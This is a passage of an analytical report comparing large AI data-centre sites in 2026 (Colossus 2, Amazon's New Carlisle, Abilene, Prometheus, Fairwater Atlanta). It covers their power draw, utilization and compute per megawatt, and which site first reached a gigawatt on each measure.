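An average also doesn't show how quickly the load changes. In synchronous training, all the chips pause together to exchange results, and their power draw falls each time. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating. The drop takes milliseconds and can recur every few seconds. Larger, less regular drops occur when a run saves its progress, restarts or stalls because of a fault.

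*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes three typical patterns of power draw. In one, power dips briefly each time the chips synchronize. In another, bursts of heavy calculation alternate with short idle periods. The third is a sustained square wave, in which the load steps repeatedly between high and low levels. Faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 cycles per second can occur within the high-power phase.

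According to Jensen and colleagues, a fast gas turbine can adjust its output by at most 10 to 20 MW per minute, far too slowly to follow such changes. The 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 are rated at 132 MW in total for the chips alone, so an 80% drop would remove about 106 MW. If each of the 18 turbines ready in January could adjust at that rate, they would together need 18 to 35 seconds to match a drop that takes a fraction of a second, so the site's Megapacks have to cover the difference.

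The swings at a real site may be smaller than this. Ardestani and colleagues found that even chips in the same run peak a few milliseconds apart, which smooths the total slightly. Several independent runs smooth it more, because their pauses rarely coincide. Musk said in April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, so its swings should have been gentler than if a single run had used every chip.

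Swings like these have become a problem for public grids. On 4 May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert with seven actions that grid companies must take. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that large computing loads had dropped or oscillated within seconds, too fast for operators to respond. Colossus 2 has mostly avoided this problem because it runs on its own turbines, but that would change with its planned 500-kilovolt link to TVA.

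One way to smooth the load is to run meaningless calculations whenever a chip would otherwise be idle, which Meta does with a small program that runs alongside training. The program can draw nearly 800 W per chip, more than three-quarters of the 1,020 W cap, and it slows training by less than 3%. On all 83,000 chips at once, it would draw about 66 MW. This method makes a site's metered power steadier and higher without training its models any faster.

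### Model FLOP utilization

A better measure of what the chips achieve is model FLOP utilization, or MFU. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. The definition is

MFU = useful operations per second / (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip).

Useful operations are those that the model's mathematics requires, not repeated calculations or filler programs. Training a standard language model takes about six useful operations per parameter for each token, the word fragment that a model reads as one unit.

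Suppose all 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 train a model with a trillion parameters and process 10 million tokens per second. The useful work is 6 × 10¹² × 10⁷, or 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Epoch AI's estimates imply a peak of about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for each chip, or 5.5 × 10²⁰ for the cluster. The MFU is the useful work divided by the cluster's peak, or about 11%. To reach 40%, the cluster would have to process almost 37 million tokens per second.

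The result depends on which peak rate goes into the formula, so an MFU figure means little without the number format. These chips have half the peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic, so the same run would score 22% against that peak.

A server can draw substantial power even when its GPUs are underused. In measurements by Newkirk and colleagues, an image classifier trained in small batches kept the GPUs only 36% busy because they spent much of their time waiting for memory. The server still drew 4.6 kW, or 59% of the highest average for any workload. That run took 26.8 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours. With batches eight times as large, the same type of model took 5.25 hours and used 30 kilowatt-hours on the same server. An idle server drew 1.8 kW, nearly a fifth of its rating.

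### The 11% figure from xAI

The figure in the example is the only utilization figure reported for xAI in 2026. In *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote that the company's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. Business Insider had reported on the memo earlier. A researcher at a rival company told Palazzolo that most competitors found it hard to exceed 40%, and called 11% "appallingly low". Her article was out by 1 May, when a personal website summarized it in *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026).

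The figure is plausible. Two outlets reported on the memo, and the figure fits Bloomberg's account that xAI's teams had trouble using their chips. But it comes from anonymous sources, and Palazzolo does not give the number format or explain how xAI calculated the average. She partly blames idle time between experiments. Strictly defined, MFU covers only time when a run is under way, so the memo may have used a broader measure that also counts idle chips.

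The 11% figure is also a poor guide to Colossus 2 in January. It describes a few weeks in the spring and covers about 500,000 GPUs. Colossus 2 had fewer than that at the time, so the figure must include Colossus 1, whose mix of chips may have lowered the average. Colossus 2, with newer and more uniform chips, could have done considerably better.

At an MFU of 11%, every chip could be running and drawing most of its rated power. Some coverage misread the figure as the share of chips in use. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* makes this mistake in its headline, which would mean that almost 490,000 of them were idle. The article also gives 43% for Meta and 46% for Google, and reports that xAI is aiming for 50%.

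If the figures are comparable, the gap in utilization matters more than most differences in site size. At 11% utilization, 500,000 chips do as much useful arithmetic as 137,500 of the same chips at 40%. xAI could have gained more computing by improving its software to reach 40% than by doubling its chips.

### Computing capacity per megawatt

Even at full utilization, a megawatt provides more computing at some sites than at others. The table uses Epoch AI's late November 2026 estimates for the five largest sites in its database.

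| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 |

Colossus 2 ranks first in both power and computing. New Carlisle ranks second in power but third in computing, with 26% more IT power than Abilene and 20% less computing. Abilene ranks first in computing per megawatt and Colossus 2 ranks third, but the four sites other than New Carlisle are within 9% of each other on this measure. Those four can't be ranked with confidence because the IT power estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4.

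New Carlisle differs from the other sites because it uses Amazon's own chip, Trainium2, which does less arithmetic per watt than a GB200. Trainium2's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic is about a quarter of a GB200's. If all of New Carlisle's computing comes from Trainium2, Epoch AI's estimates imply about 830 W of IT power per chip, compared with 2,170 W for each GB200 at Colossus 2. On these figures, a GB200 can do 3.8 times as much arithmetic for 2.6 times as much power.

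Comparing the chips by peak arithmetic favors Nvidia's design. By the makers' specifications, Trainium2 can read 2.9 terabytes per second from its memory and a GB200 can read 8, but their memory speeds per watt of IT power are within about 6% of each other. Memory speed often limits inference, because a chip has to read much of the model for each new token, so Amazon's chips may be at less of a disadvantage there than they are in H100-equivalents.

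The figure for New Carlisle is also less certain than the one for Colossus 2. SpaceX disclosed how many chips it had in its first clusters, but for most sites Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from IT power. For servers without Nvidia chips, it assumes each watt of chip power needs 1.74 W of IT power, the ratio for Nvidia's GB200 system. If Amazon's servers use less power for supporting equipment than this ratio implies, New Carlisle has more chips, and more computing per megawatt, than the table shows.

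Differences in utilization could also reverse the order. New Carlisle would match Abilene's useful output if it ran at an MFU of 37% and Abilene at 30%. Colossus 2 has 45% more computing capacity than Abilene, but it would do only about half as much useful arithmetic if its MFU were still 11%. Its MFU may well be higher by now, since other companies run their own software on roughly half of its chips.

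## Sites used by OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft

Three of Colossus 2's main rivals were also well short of a gigawatt when Musk made his announcement in January 2026: Stargate Abilene in Texas (used by OpenAI), Meta's Prometheus in Ohio and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta in Georgia. But Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta probably had more computing equipment running than Colossus 2. Of the three, only Abilene seems to have passed a gigawatt of facility power since then, in about November.

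The table's facility power figures are IT power estimates from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Meta Prometheus* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.4 for Abilene and 1.2 to 1.4 for the other two. Epoch AI's default of 1.2 suits large operators such as Meta and Microsoft, but outside developers built part of Prometheus and all of Fairwater Atlanta, so 1.4 may fit those sites better.

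| Date in 2026 | Abilene: IT / facility power | Prometheus: IT / facility power | Fairwater Atlanta: IT / facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | 206 / 288 MW | 368 / 442–515 MW | 321 / 385–449 MW |
| Late May | 412 / 577 MW | 368 / 442–515 MW | 321 / 385–449 MW |
| Mid-June | 412 / 577 MW | 368 / 442–515 MW | 636 / 763–890 MW |
| Mid-September | 618 / 865 MW | 471 / 565–659 MW | 636 / 763–890 MW |
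| Early December | 824 / 1,154 MW | 676 / 811–946 MW | 636 / 763–890 MW |

Colossus 2 had about 239 MW of IT power on the day of Musk's post, more than Abilene but less than Fairwater Atlanta or Prometheus. The estimate for Prometheus is over one and a half times the Colossus 2 figure and is based partly on a satellite image taken the day after the post. Colossus 2 would have ranked first among the four only if xAI had already installed its second batch of chips, which would have brought its total to 490 MW.

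### Abilene: from a 1.2 GW design to a working site

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data center program by OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. According to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, Lancium finds the site's land and provides its power infrastructure, Crusoe constructs the buildings, and Oracle and OpenAI equip them. Oracle owns the chips. The design has eight buildings, each with 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and a total facility power of about 1.2 GW.

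Crusoe announced on 30 September 2025 that the first phase at Abilene, two buildings, was "live", a term as ambiguous as "operational" in Musk's post. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* took this to mean that both buildings were working 12 months after vertical construction began, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. But a satellite image from four days before the announcement showed trucks and construction equipment still at the second building. Epoch AI dates that building's start of operation to 24 December, which makes the construction time 15 months.

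Those two buildings were the only ones running in mid-January 2026. The third seemed to have all its power and cooling equipment, and the fourth had about 80% of its chillers. The other four had few or no chillers.

Abilene gets its electricity from the grid, which includes local wind power, and from its own gas turbines. Lockwood, who keeps online notes on large computing sites, describes a January 2025 application for a 360.5 MW gas plant, intended as backup. The site also had a 200 MW substation, and a 1 GW substation was nearly finished in January. The gas plant looked complete by March. Together, the plant and the smaller substation could supply about 560 MW, nearly twice what the first two buildings needed.

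By late July the larger substation looked complete too, which would bring total supply capacity to about 1.56 GW. Abilene may therefore have passed a gigawatt of supply capacity with less than 0.6 GW of facility power in operation. This depends on how much power the grid operator had agreed to deliver, because a substation's rating is only the most it can handle.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, put the Abilene site's operating capacity at 0.6 GW, which turned out to be twice the true figure. The estimate counted the facility power of four buildings, at about 147 MW each. The third and fourth looked complete in an image from 24 March, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two.

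Five days later, Oracle posted, "In Abilene, 200MW is already operational," which matched the IT power of only two buildings. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected its figure the same day to about 300 MW of facility power and moved the expected start of the last two buildings from July to November.

The best evidence for Abilene's later growth comes from Oracle's earnings call on 10 September. Clay Magouyrk, an Oracle executive, said the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, representing 618 MW and 75% of the total. That is 103 MW of IT power per building, the same as an earlier figure from Crusoe. "Delivered" probably meant that the chips were installed, since Oracle owns them and rents them out, but it could mean something less than ready to use.

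Six buildings at Abilene have a facility power of 865 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 882 MW if each uses 147 MW. A seventh raises the total to between 1,009 and 1,029 MW, so Abilene passed a gigawatt of facility power when its seventh building began operating, after 10 September.

The exact date when the last two buildings started is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates around 1 November, reasoning that Building 8 looked about the same in March as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 started seven months after that. But Epoch AI's timeline now has Building 3 starting on 23 May, almost eight months after the September image. Applying the longer interval to Building 8 gives about 18 November.

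November is the most likely month for Abilene to reach a gigawatt, but this is an estimate and the date could be later. Oracle announced the third pair of buildings 110 days after the estimated start of the second, and the same interval would put the last pair at the end of December. Oracle has given no date for the last pair, and the latest high-resolution image is from July.

The next table shows how the published figures compare with the buildings in operation at the time.

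| Published figure | What it covered | Facility power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.2 GW, the design | Facility power of eight buildings | None when construction began |
| "Live", September 2025 | First phase of two buildings | 144 MW |
| 0.6 GW, April 2026 | Facility power of four buildings | 288 MW |
| 618 MW, September 2026 | IT power of six buildings | 865 MW |
| 824 MW, November 2026 | IT power of eight buildings | 1,154 MW |

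Abilene's facility power quadrupled between April and November, although the November figure of 824 MW is only 37% higher than the April figure of 0.6 GW. The two figures are not comparable because the April one included two buildings that were not yet running and the November one left out cooling and electrical losses.

Abilene's eight buildings are designed for a total of 824 MW of IT power, so the site will not reach a gigawatt as designed. OpenAI had planned to expand it to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the first chips there to start operating in September 2027.

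### Prometheus: Meta's claim to be first

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named Prometheus in a post on 14 July 2025 and said it was "coming online in '26", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025). On 30 July he told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that "we think it'll be the world's first 1GW+ cluster". Musk had made the same prediction about Colossus 2 in May. Like Musk, Zuckerberg did not specify what the gigawatt would measure, but his "we think" marked the claim as a forecast.

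The forecast was wrong if it referred to the site in New Albany, Ohio. Prometheus had about 368 MW of IT power there on 18 January 2026 and stayed at that level until the summer. By early December it had an estimated 676 MW, which would need a peak PUE of 1.48 to bring facility power to a gigawatt. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had both passed a gigawatt of facility power months earlier.

Meta designed Prometheus to be built quickly. It used ordinary data centers and space rented from other operators, and it also put up large tents with aluminum frames and weatherproof fabric. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2025 that the tents used prefabricated power and cooling equipment and had no diesel generators. Meta might have to stop some computing on the hottest summer days. Epoch AI estimates that the site uses Nvidia's B300 chips.

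The tents went up faster than the power plants meant to supply them. Two gas plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, each serve a group of six tents. Five of the southern tents looked structurally complete on 18 May 2026, but work continued on both the tents and Socrates South. Infrared drone video from 31 August showed hot roof vents on four of the six southern tents. Turbines rated at a combined 138.8 MW were running at Socrates South, about 69% of its 200 MW capacity, which is consistent with four of the six tents working.

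The video also gives a rough check on Prometheus's peak PUE. The four tents account for about 103 MW of IT power. If the plant alone supplied them, their facility power was at most 138.8 MW, or 1.35 times their IT power. At that ratio, the whole site would have about 910 MW of facility power in December. The other buildings have different designs, so the ratio is only a rough guide to them, but the result is another sign that Prometheus is still below a gigawatt.

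Twelve more tents, in the north of the site, looked complete at the end of August, but none was running. Six depend on Socrates North, which still had no turbines in operation on 8 September. The other six depend on a third plant, Socrates the Younger, which is not due until the third quarter of 2028, so those six could stand unused for almost two years.

With enough electricity and chips, Prometheus might have reached a gigawatt by the end of August. Each tent has about 26 MW of IT power, so the fourteen idle tents would have raised the site's total from 471 to about 830 MW, or between 996 and 1,162 MW of facility power. The power plants were probably the main reason Meta missed its target.

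The December figure of 676 MW depends on Socrates North having started on time. Project documents gave dates such as "November 2026" and "late 2026" for the plants, and Epoch AI made its estimate in October. If the northern plant is late, Prometheus has about 520 MW of IT power, assuming the last two southern tents are running.

In June 2026, the newsletter Measured AI gave a very different account in *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, writing that Meta had reached 1 GW well within a conventional construction schedule. Its total included rented data centers and cloud capacity elsewhere in the region, which Meta connects to the campus over a network called Backend Aggregation. Prometheus had 442 to 515 MW of facility power at the time, so the outside capacity would have had to supply about half a gigawatt.

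Meta may well regard all of this as one cluster. But by the same rule, Amazon could count Project Rainier's buildings in three states as one cluster, and Rainier may have had a gigawatt around the beginning of 2026. Defining Prometheus more widely therefore brings it closer to a gigawatt but doesn't make it first.

Estimates of Prometheus have also changed as analysts learned more about its buildings. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed five data centers and a tent from the total after an industry expert said they were not used for the AI cluster, contrary to its earlier assumption. In June, Epoch AI still estimated that Prometheus had 680,000 H100-equivalents on 18 May and listed it as the world's largest site by computing power on 28 May. Its current timeline gives 419,000 for 18 May and no longer shows Prometheus in the lead.

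Meta's Prometheus should pass a gigawatt of facility power in 2027. If its peak PUE is 1.4, that requires 714 MW of IT power, which Epoch AI expects in January. If its peak PUE is 1.2, it requires 833 MW, which Epoch AI expects in July. Prometheus won't reach a gigawatt of IT power until the third gas plant is running in 2028.

Meta's larger project is Hyperion in Louisiana, which Zuckerberg said could grow to 5 GW over several years. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* shows three complete buildings in September 2026 but no computing equipment in operation. It projects 1,117 MW of IT power at the end of 2028, when two new gas plants are due, and 2,064 MW a year later.

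### Fairwater Atlanta: a site with no gigawatt claim

Fairwater Atlanta is in Fayetteville, near Atlanta. Microsoft did not claim to have a gigawatt there when it announced the site in November 2025. It declined to tell The Wall Street Journal (2025) how much electricity the site uses, and said "multigigawatts" only of its whole Fairwater network.

A Microsoft manager told The Wall Street Journal that spreading power demand across a network of sites would let the company grow without overloading any one utility. Meta and xAI instead each put as much power as they could in one place, and both had to build gas plants to do it.

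Fairwater Atlanta takes its electricity from the grid. Lockwood traces its supply to a 230-kilovolt transmission line with close connections to coal and gas plants. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Announces Fairwater, Its AI Superfactory Located in Atlanta*, Microsoft considers the local grid reliable enough to do without expensive backup generators. Microsoft aims to have power 99.99% of the time for what 99.9% usually costs, which would mean about 53 minutes without power each year instead of nearly nine hours. Energy storage, limits on the chips' power and extra computing tasks smooth out swings in demand.

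The developer QTS built Fairwater Atlanta, and Microsoft is the tenant. The site contains Nvidia's GB200 chips, the same type as in Colossus 2's first cluster, and OpenAI probably uses some of them for training. Two buildings with 321 MW of IT power were running by 14 October 2025. According to Epoch AI's June 2026 data, they made Fairwater Atlanta the world's largest known site by computing capacity for about ten weeks, until Amazon's New Carlisle site overtook it in late December.

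The campus's IT power stayed at 321 MW through January. In February the fourth building seemed to have all its equipment, but there was still a lot of construction around it. Buildings 3 and 4 probably began operating in mid-June, raising the total to 636 MW. Epoch AI projects no further growth. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will rent them.

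Fairwater Atlanta has never had a gigawatt of facility power and may never reach that level. To do so, it would need a peak PUE of 1.57, much higher than is likely for a new data center of its kind.

The planned capacity of Microsoft's sister site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is much larger. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the first building there to 16 April 2026 and gives it 369 MW of IT power. The two Fairwater sites have thus had a combined IT power of about 1,005 MW since mid-June, so Microsoft passed a gigawatt then if two linked sites count as one cluster.

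In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected that the Wisconsin site would have four buildings and reach 3.3 GW by late 2027. Microsoft has since redesigned the site to have eleven buildings. The current projection is 2,263 MW of IT power in May 2028, or roughly 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power.

### The November 2025 forecast and its outcome

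In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would each pass a gigawatt of facility power in the first seven months of 2026. None did so in the month forecast. The table's outcome for New Carlisle is based on Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and a peak PUE of 1.2.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | Estimated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
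| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | About 10 May 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Not reached, and no further growth projected |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached; expected between January and July 2027 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 |

The forecast correctly put New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2, but it was too optimistic about every site. The delays had different causes. Colossus 2 had too little cooling and too few turbines. Prometheus had finished tents but not enough electricity to run them. At Abilene, the buildings took longer to bring into service than their appearance suggested.

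Fairwater Atlanta falls short of a gigawatt mostly because of its size. Its last two buildings started about three months after the forecast date, but the site would have fallen short even if they had started on time. Epoch AI had called the site borderline and said that facility power was typically about 1.3 times IT power. At that ratio, a gigawatt facility would need about 770 MW of IT power, a fifth more than the current estimate of 636 MW.

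Computers often started work months after their building looked finished. At Abilene, the third and fourth buildings took about two months after they looked complete in a March image. The first southern tents at Prometheus took up to three and a half months, and Fairwater Atlanta's fourth building took four. Permits and construction schedules often give a building's expected completion date, so a forecast based on them can easily be a few months early.

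Abilene's last two buildings were structurally complete by late July, though workers were still fitting them out. If the same lag of two to four months applies, they would start operating between late September and late November, which supports November as a reasonable date for the site to reach a gigawatt. Construction progress is a much less reliable guide at Prometheus, where the tents depend on new power plants.

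## Amazon's New Carlisle site and the question of who was first

New Carlisle, the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, probably passed a gigawatt of facility power in March 2026, about seven weeks before Colossus 2. Amazon has no clear lead on stricter measures. The two sites reached a gigawatt of IT power too close together to tell which was first, and only Colossus 2 seems to have reached a gigawatt of server power.

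Neither New Carlisle nor Colossus 2 had a gigawatt of equipment running when Musk made his announcement on 17 January. New Carlisle was closer, with about 626 MW of IT power, compared with 239 to 490 MW at Colossus 2.

### What Amazon built in Indiana

Amazon's contractors began clearing farmland near New Carlisle in February 2024. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction to September 2024. It describes a 1,200-acre campus with 30 planned buildings, each larger than 200,000 square feet, that will eventually draw 2.2 GW. The site gets its electricity from the grid, so Amazon did not have to install gas turbines as xAI did. It uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips and, according to OODAloop's *At Amazon's Biggest Data Center, Everything Is Supersized for A.I*, was built for a single customer, Anthropic.

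In October 2025 Amazon's executives described the site by its number of chips. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, AWS, told CNBC that Anthropic was already running about 500,000 chips in Indiana, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*. SiliconANGLE (2025) put nearly 500,000 chips in seven buildings. On 30 October Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described a cluster of more than 500,000 chips "going to 1 million", according to PPC Land's *AWS activates Project Rainier with 500,000 Trainium2 chips*.

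The word "operational" caused confusion here too. DataCenterNews wrote that the campus had become "fully operational" in October, but the same article counted seven working buildings out of 30. Epoch AI estimated that those seven had 398 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is 478 MW of facility power, less than a quarter of the 2.2 GW planned.

Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) reported that Amazon was aiming for more than a million Project Rainier chips by the end of 2025. If Amazon had installed them all in Indiana on schedule, New Carlisle would have reached a gigawatt before Musk's post. Epoch AI's estimate of computing capacity in the first seven buildings corresponds to about 457,000 Trainium2 chips, close to Amazon's own figure. At that count, each chip uses about 870 W of IT power, so a million chips would need about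 870 MW of IT power and 1,045 MW of facility power.

But New Carlisle probably did not have enough finished buildings to hold a million chips. Epoch AI counts eleven in operation at the end of December, with room for about 717,000 chips. Amazon could still have reached a million by also using its Mississippi site, where Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* implies about 326,000 more.

### How Epoch AI dates the buildings

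The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of IT power at New Carlisle, converted to facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Facility power | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 478 MW | Roofs complete for over five months |
| 23 December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 751 MW | Roofs complete for over seven months; generators and roof chimneys look finished |
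| 23 March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 1,092 MW | Time that earlier buildings took from a similar state |
| 19 October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | Five months after the estimated roof date, plus four months |

These dates are less certain than the ones for Colossus 2. Amazon cools its standard buildings with outside air and puts no visible fans around them, so Epoch AI cannot apply its cooling model and looks at roofs and backup generators instead. A finished roof and a full row of generators show that a building could be ready, but they don't show whether Amazon has installed the chips or switched them on.

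Only the first group of buildings has outside confirmation. Epoch AI dates Garman's remark to 17 October 2025, so the seven buildings were running by then, though the remark doesn't establish that they started in June. DataCenterNews reports that they were working within seven months of September 2024, which would be about two months before Epoch AI's June date.

The most important date in the series, 23 March 2026, is an estimate. On 9 February, a few of the generators at Buildings 12–16 still looked incomplete, and Epoch AI thought the buildings were unlikely to be running. It calculated the date by assuming that they would take as long as the previous group had from a similar stage. In its 3 June entry, Epoch AI mentions unfinished equipment only at Buildings 17 and 18, which suggests that the work on Buildings 12–16 was over by then. New Carlisle therefore probably reached a gigawatt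 of facility power between 9 February and 3 June, and 23 March is a reasonable estimate within that period.

The October date is even less certain, because the latest high-resolution image is from 3 June and cannot show whether the buildings opened after that. Epoch AI's June data listed Buildings 17 and 18 as due to open on 21 June. Epoch AI later added four months because the buildings still needed testing and the equipment beside them was unfinished.

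Other evidence supports the estimate of about 57 MW of IT power per building for the first 16. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a 2025 article copied on neonvagabond.xyz, puts the first seven buildings at about 525 MW, or 75 MW each. That is a third more than Epoch AI's figure for IT power but only a tenth more than its figure for facility power, so the article's figure probably includes cooling and electrical losses. The planned 2.2 GW for 30 buildings works out to a similar 73 MW each. At 73 to 75 MW each, eleven buildings would have 800 to 825 MW of facility power and sixteen would have about 1,170 to 1,200 MW. These figures also imply that New Carlisle passed a gigawatt when Buildings 12–16 opened.

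In Epoch AI's data, Buildings 17 and 18 add about 1,040 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with 754 for the first sixteen buildings. The higher rate matches that of the buildings planned for 2028, where Epoch AI assumes Amazon will use its newer Trainium3 chips. Epoch AI may therefore have assumed Trainium3 in Buildings 17 and 18 as well, although its summary of the site mentions only Trainium2.

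### When each site passed a gigawatt

The next table compares the two sites on each measure, using a peak PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for the Colossus sites.

| Measure | New Carlisle | Colossus 2 | Which was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design capacity, with part of the site running | June 2025 | October 2025 | New Carlisle |
| Supply capacity | March 2026 or earlier | Mid-April to mid-May 2026 | Probably New Carlisle |
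| Facility power | March 2026 (1,092 MW) | About 10 May 2026 (1,324 MW by 15 June) | Probably New Carlisle |
| IT power | October 2026 (1,037 MW) | October 2026 (1,246 MW) | Too close to separate |
| Server power | Not reached (910 MW) | October 2026 (1,093 MW) | Colossus 2 |
| Average power drawn by the whole site | Not reached (about 750–995 MW) | June to November 2026 | Probably Colossus 2 |
| Facility power, counting Colossus 1 with Colossus 2 | March 2026 | Mid-January to early April 2026 | Unclear |
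| IT power, counting Colossus 1 with Colossus 2 | October 2026 | About 2 May 2026 | The two Colossus sites |

The supply date for New Carlisle is inferred from its facility power, because Amazon could not have run the equipment without electricity. The grid connection may have reached a gigawatt well before March.

Measured by facility power, Amazon reached a gigawatt on 23 March, 48 days before xAI did on 10 May, but xAI built faster. Colossus 2 took just over 14 months from the first land clearing to a gigawatt. New Carlisle took more than 25 months from its first clearing, or about 18 from the construction date in DataCenterNews. Some of the difference is because xAI bought a warehouse that already had walls and a roof, while Amazon started with fields. Musk could fairly have boasted about the speed of construction.

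Epoch AI dates New Carlisle's last step in IT power to 19 October, and the assessment that took Colossus 2 past a gigawatt reportedly dates from 28 October. The nine-day gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either date. SpaceX's filings point to an earlier date for Colossus 2, possibly the end of June, if all the chips in SpaceX's total were where the company implied.

The server power figures come from dividing IT power by Epoch AI's standard ratio of 1.14. To reach a gigawatt of server power, New Carlisle would need about 10% more IT power than Epoch AI estimates it has. Even at 80% of its capacity, the top of the range Epoch AI considers typical, it would draw just under a gigawatt. Neither site reaches a gigawatt counting the chips alone, though Colossus 2 is closer, at about 714 MW.

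### Whether New Carlisle is a training cluster

New Carlisle has as good a claim to being a gigawatt training cluster as Colossus 2, which Musk said was the first. One company uses the whole site. According to OODAloop, Amazon planned to connect every chip with fiber so that the complex would form a single machine. *Amazon's Constellation of Compute* describes a larger plan to link the Indiana buildings with data centers elsewhere in an "ultracluster", with Anthropic as the first customer.

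SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic also uses the site for inference, and most of Project Rainier's chips were reportedly doing inference in October 2025. Under a strict definition of a training cluster, this could disqualify New Carlisle. But SpaceX had agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic by the time Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt of facility power. Neither Amazon nor SpaceX appears to have reported a single training run that needed a gigawatt.

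### Counting more than one site

xAI's position improves if Colossus 1 counts as part of the same cluster. The older site has had 340 MW of IT power since November 2025, according to Epoch AI. Added to Colossus 2, that makes 830 MW on 6 April 2026 and 1,286 MW on 15 June. If growth was steady between those dates, the pair passed a gigawatt of IT power around 2 May, more than five months before New Carlisle.

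The two Colossus sites had a combined facility power of about 811 MW in mid-January and 1,162 MW on 6 April. New Carlisle's date of 23 March falls between those dates, so Epoch AI's estimates can't show which came first. If xAI had installed the second batch of chips at Colossus 2 by mid-January, the two sites nominally had a gigawatt when Musk posted.

The distance between the two sites and xAI's reported trouble linking them are good reasons not to count them as one cluster. Anthropic also took over Colossus 1 in May, around the time their combined IT power would have reached a gigawatt.

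Amazon would also come out ahead if two sites were counted as one cluster for both companies. Its Mississippi site has had about 284 MW of IT power since June 2025. Adding New Carlisle brings the total to 910 MW of IT power and 1,092 MW of facility power on 23 December 2025, more than three weeks before Musk's post. The pair would have passed a gigawatt of IT power in March 2026, with 1,194 MW, still ahead of the two Colossus sites. The Mississippi site is about 1,000 km from New Carlisle, and Epoch AI describes it only as a likely part of Project Rainier, but anyone who combines the two Colossus sites would still need a reason to count Amazon's separately.

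### Design capacity and Abilene

SpaceX's definition of "gigawatt-scale" covers anything designed for about a gigawatt, even a site that hasn't been built, so the table also requires part of the site to be running.

OpenAI's Abilene site, which has a design capacity of 1.2 GW, met this test before Colossus 2 did. According to Epoch AI, the first building at Abilene was operating by 26 September 2025 and the first cluster at Colossus 2 by 19 October. Epoch AI originally thought that a second Abilene building was also running by then, but the test requires only one.

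New Carlisle was probably ahead of both. Epoch AI estimates that the site's first seven buildings started operating in June 2025, and the article on neonvagabond.xyz also says that Amazon launched the first phase that summer. The order would change only if the buildings had started more than three months later than Epoch AI estimates. Amazon would then have had about three weeks to go from its first working chips to the 500,000 that Garman described in mid-October.

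Being first by this measure means little, because the 1.2 GW Abilene project qualified with one building of about 103 MW of IT power. The other buildings were a long way from use. When the developer Crusoe announced that it had "topped off" the eighth building, The Information pointed out that this referred only to the structural frame. The same article gave mid-2026 as the expected date for the full 1.2 GW, which was several months too early.

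### How far errors could change the order

New Carlisle's lead in facility power depends on a fairly small margin. At a peak PUE of 1.2, it needed 833 MW of IT power to reach a gigawatt, and Epoch AI's March estimate is 910 MW. If that estimate is more than 9% too high, New Carlisle was still below a gigawatt in March. It may then not have reached one until October, with Buildings 17 and 18, in which case Colossus 2 was first.

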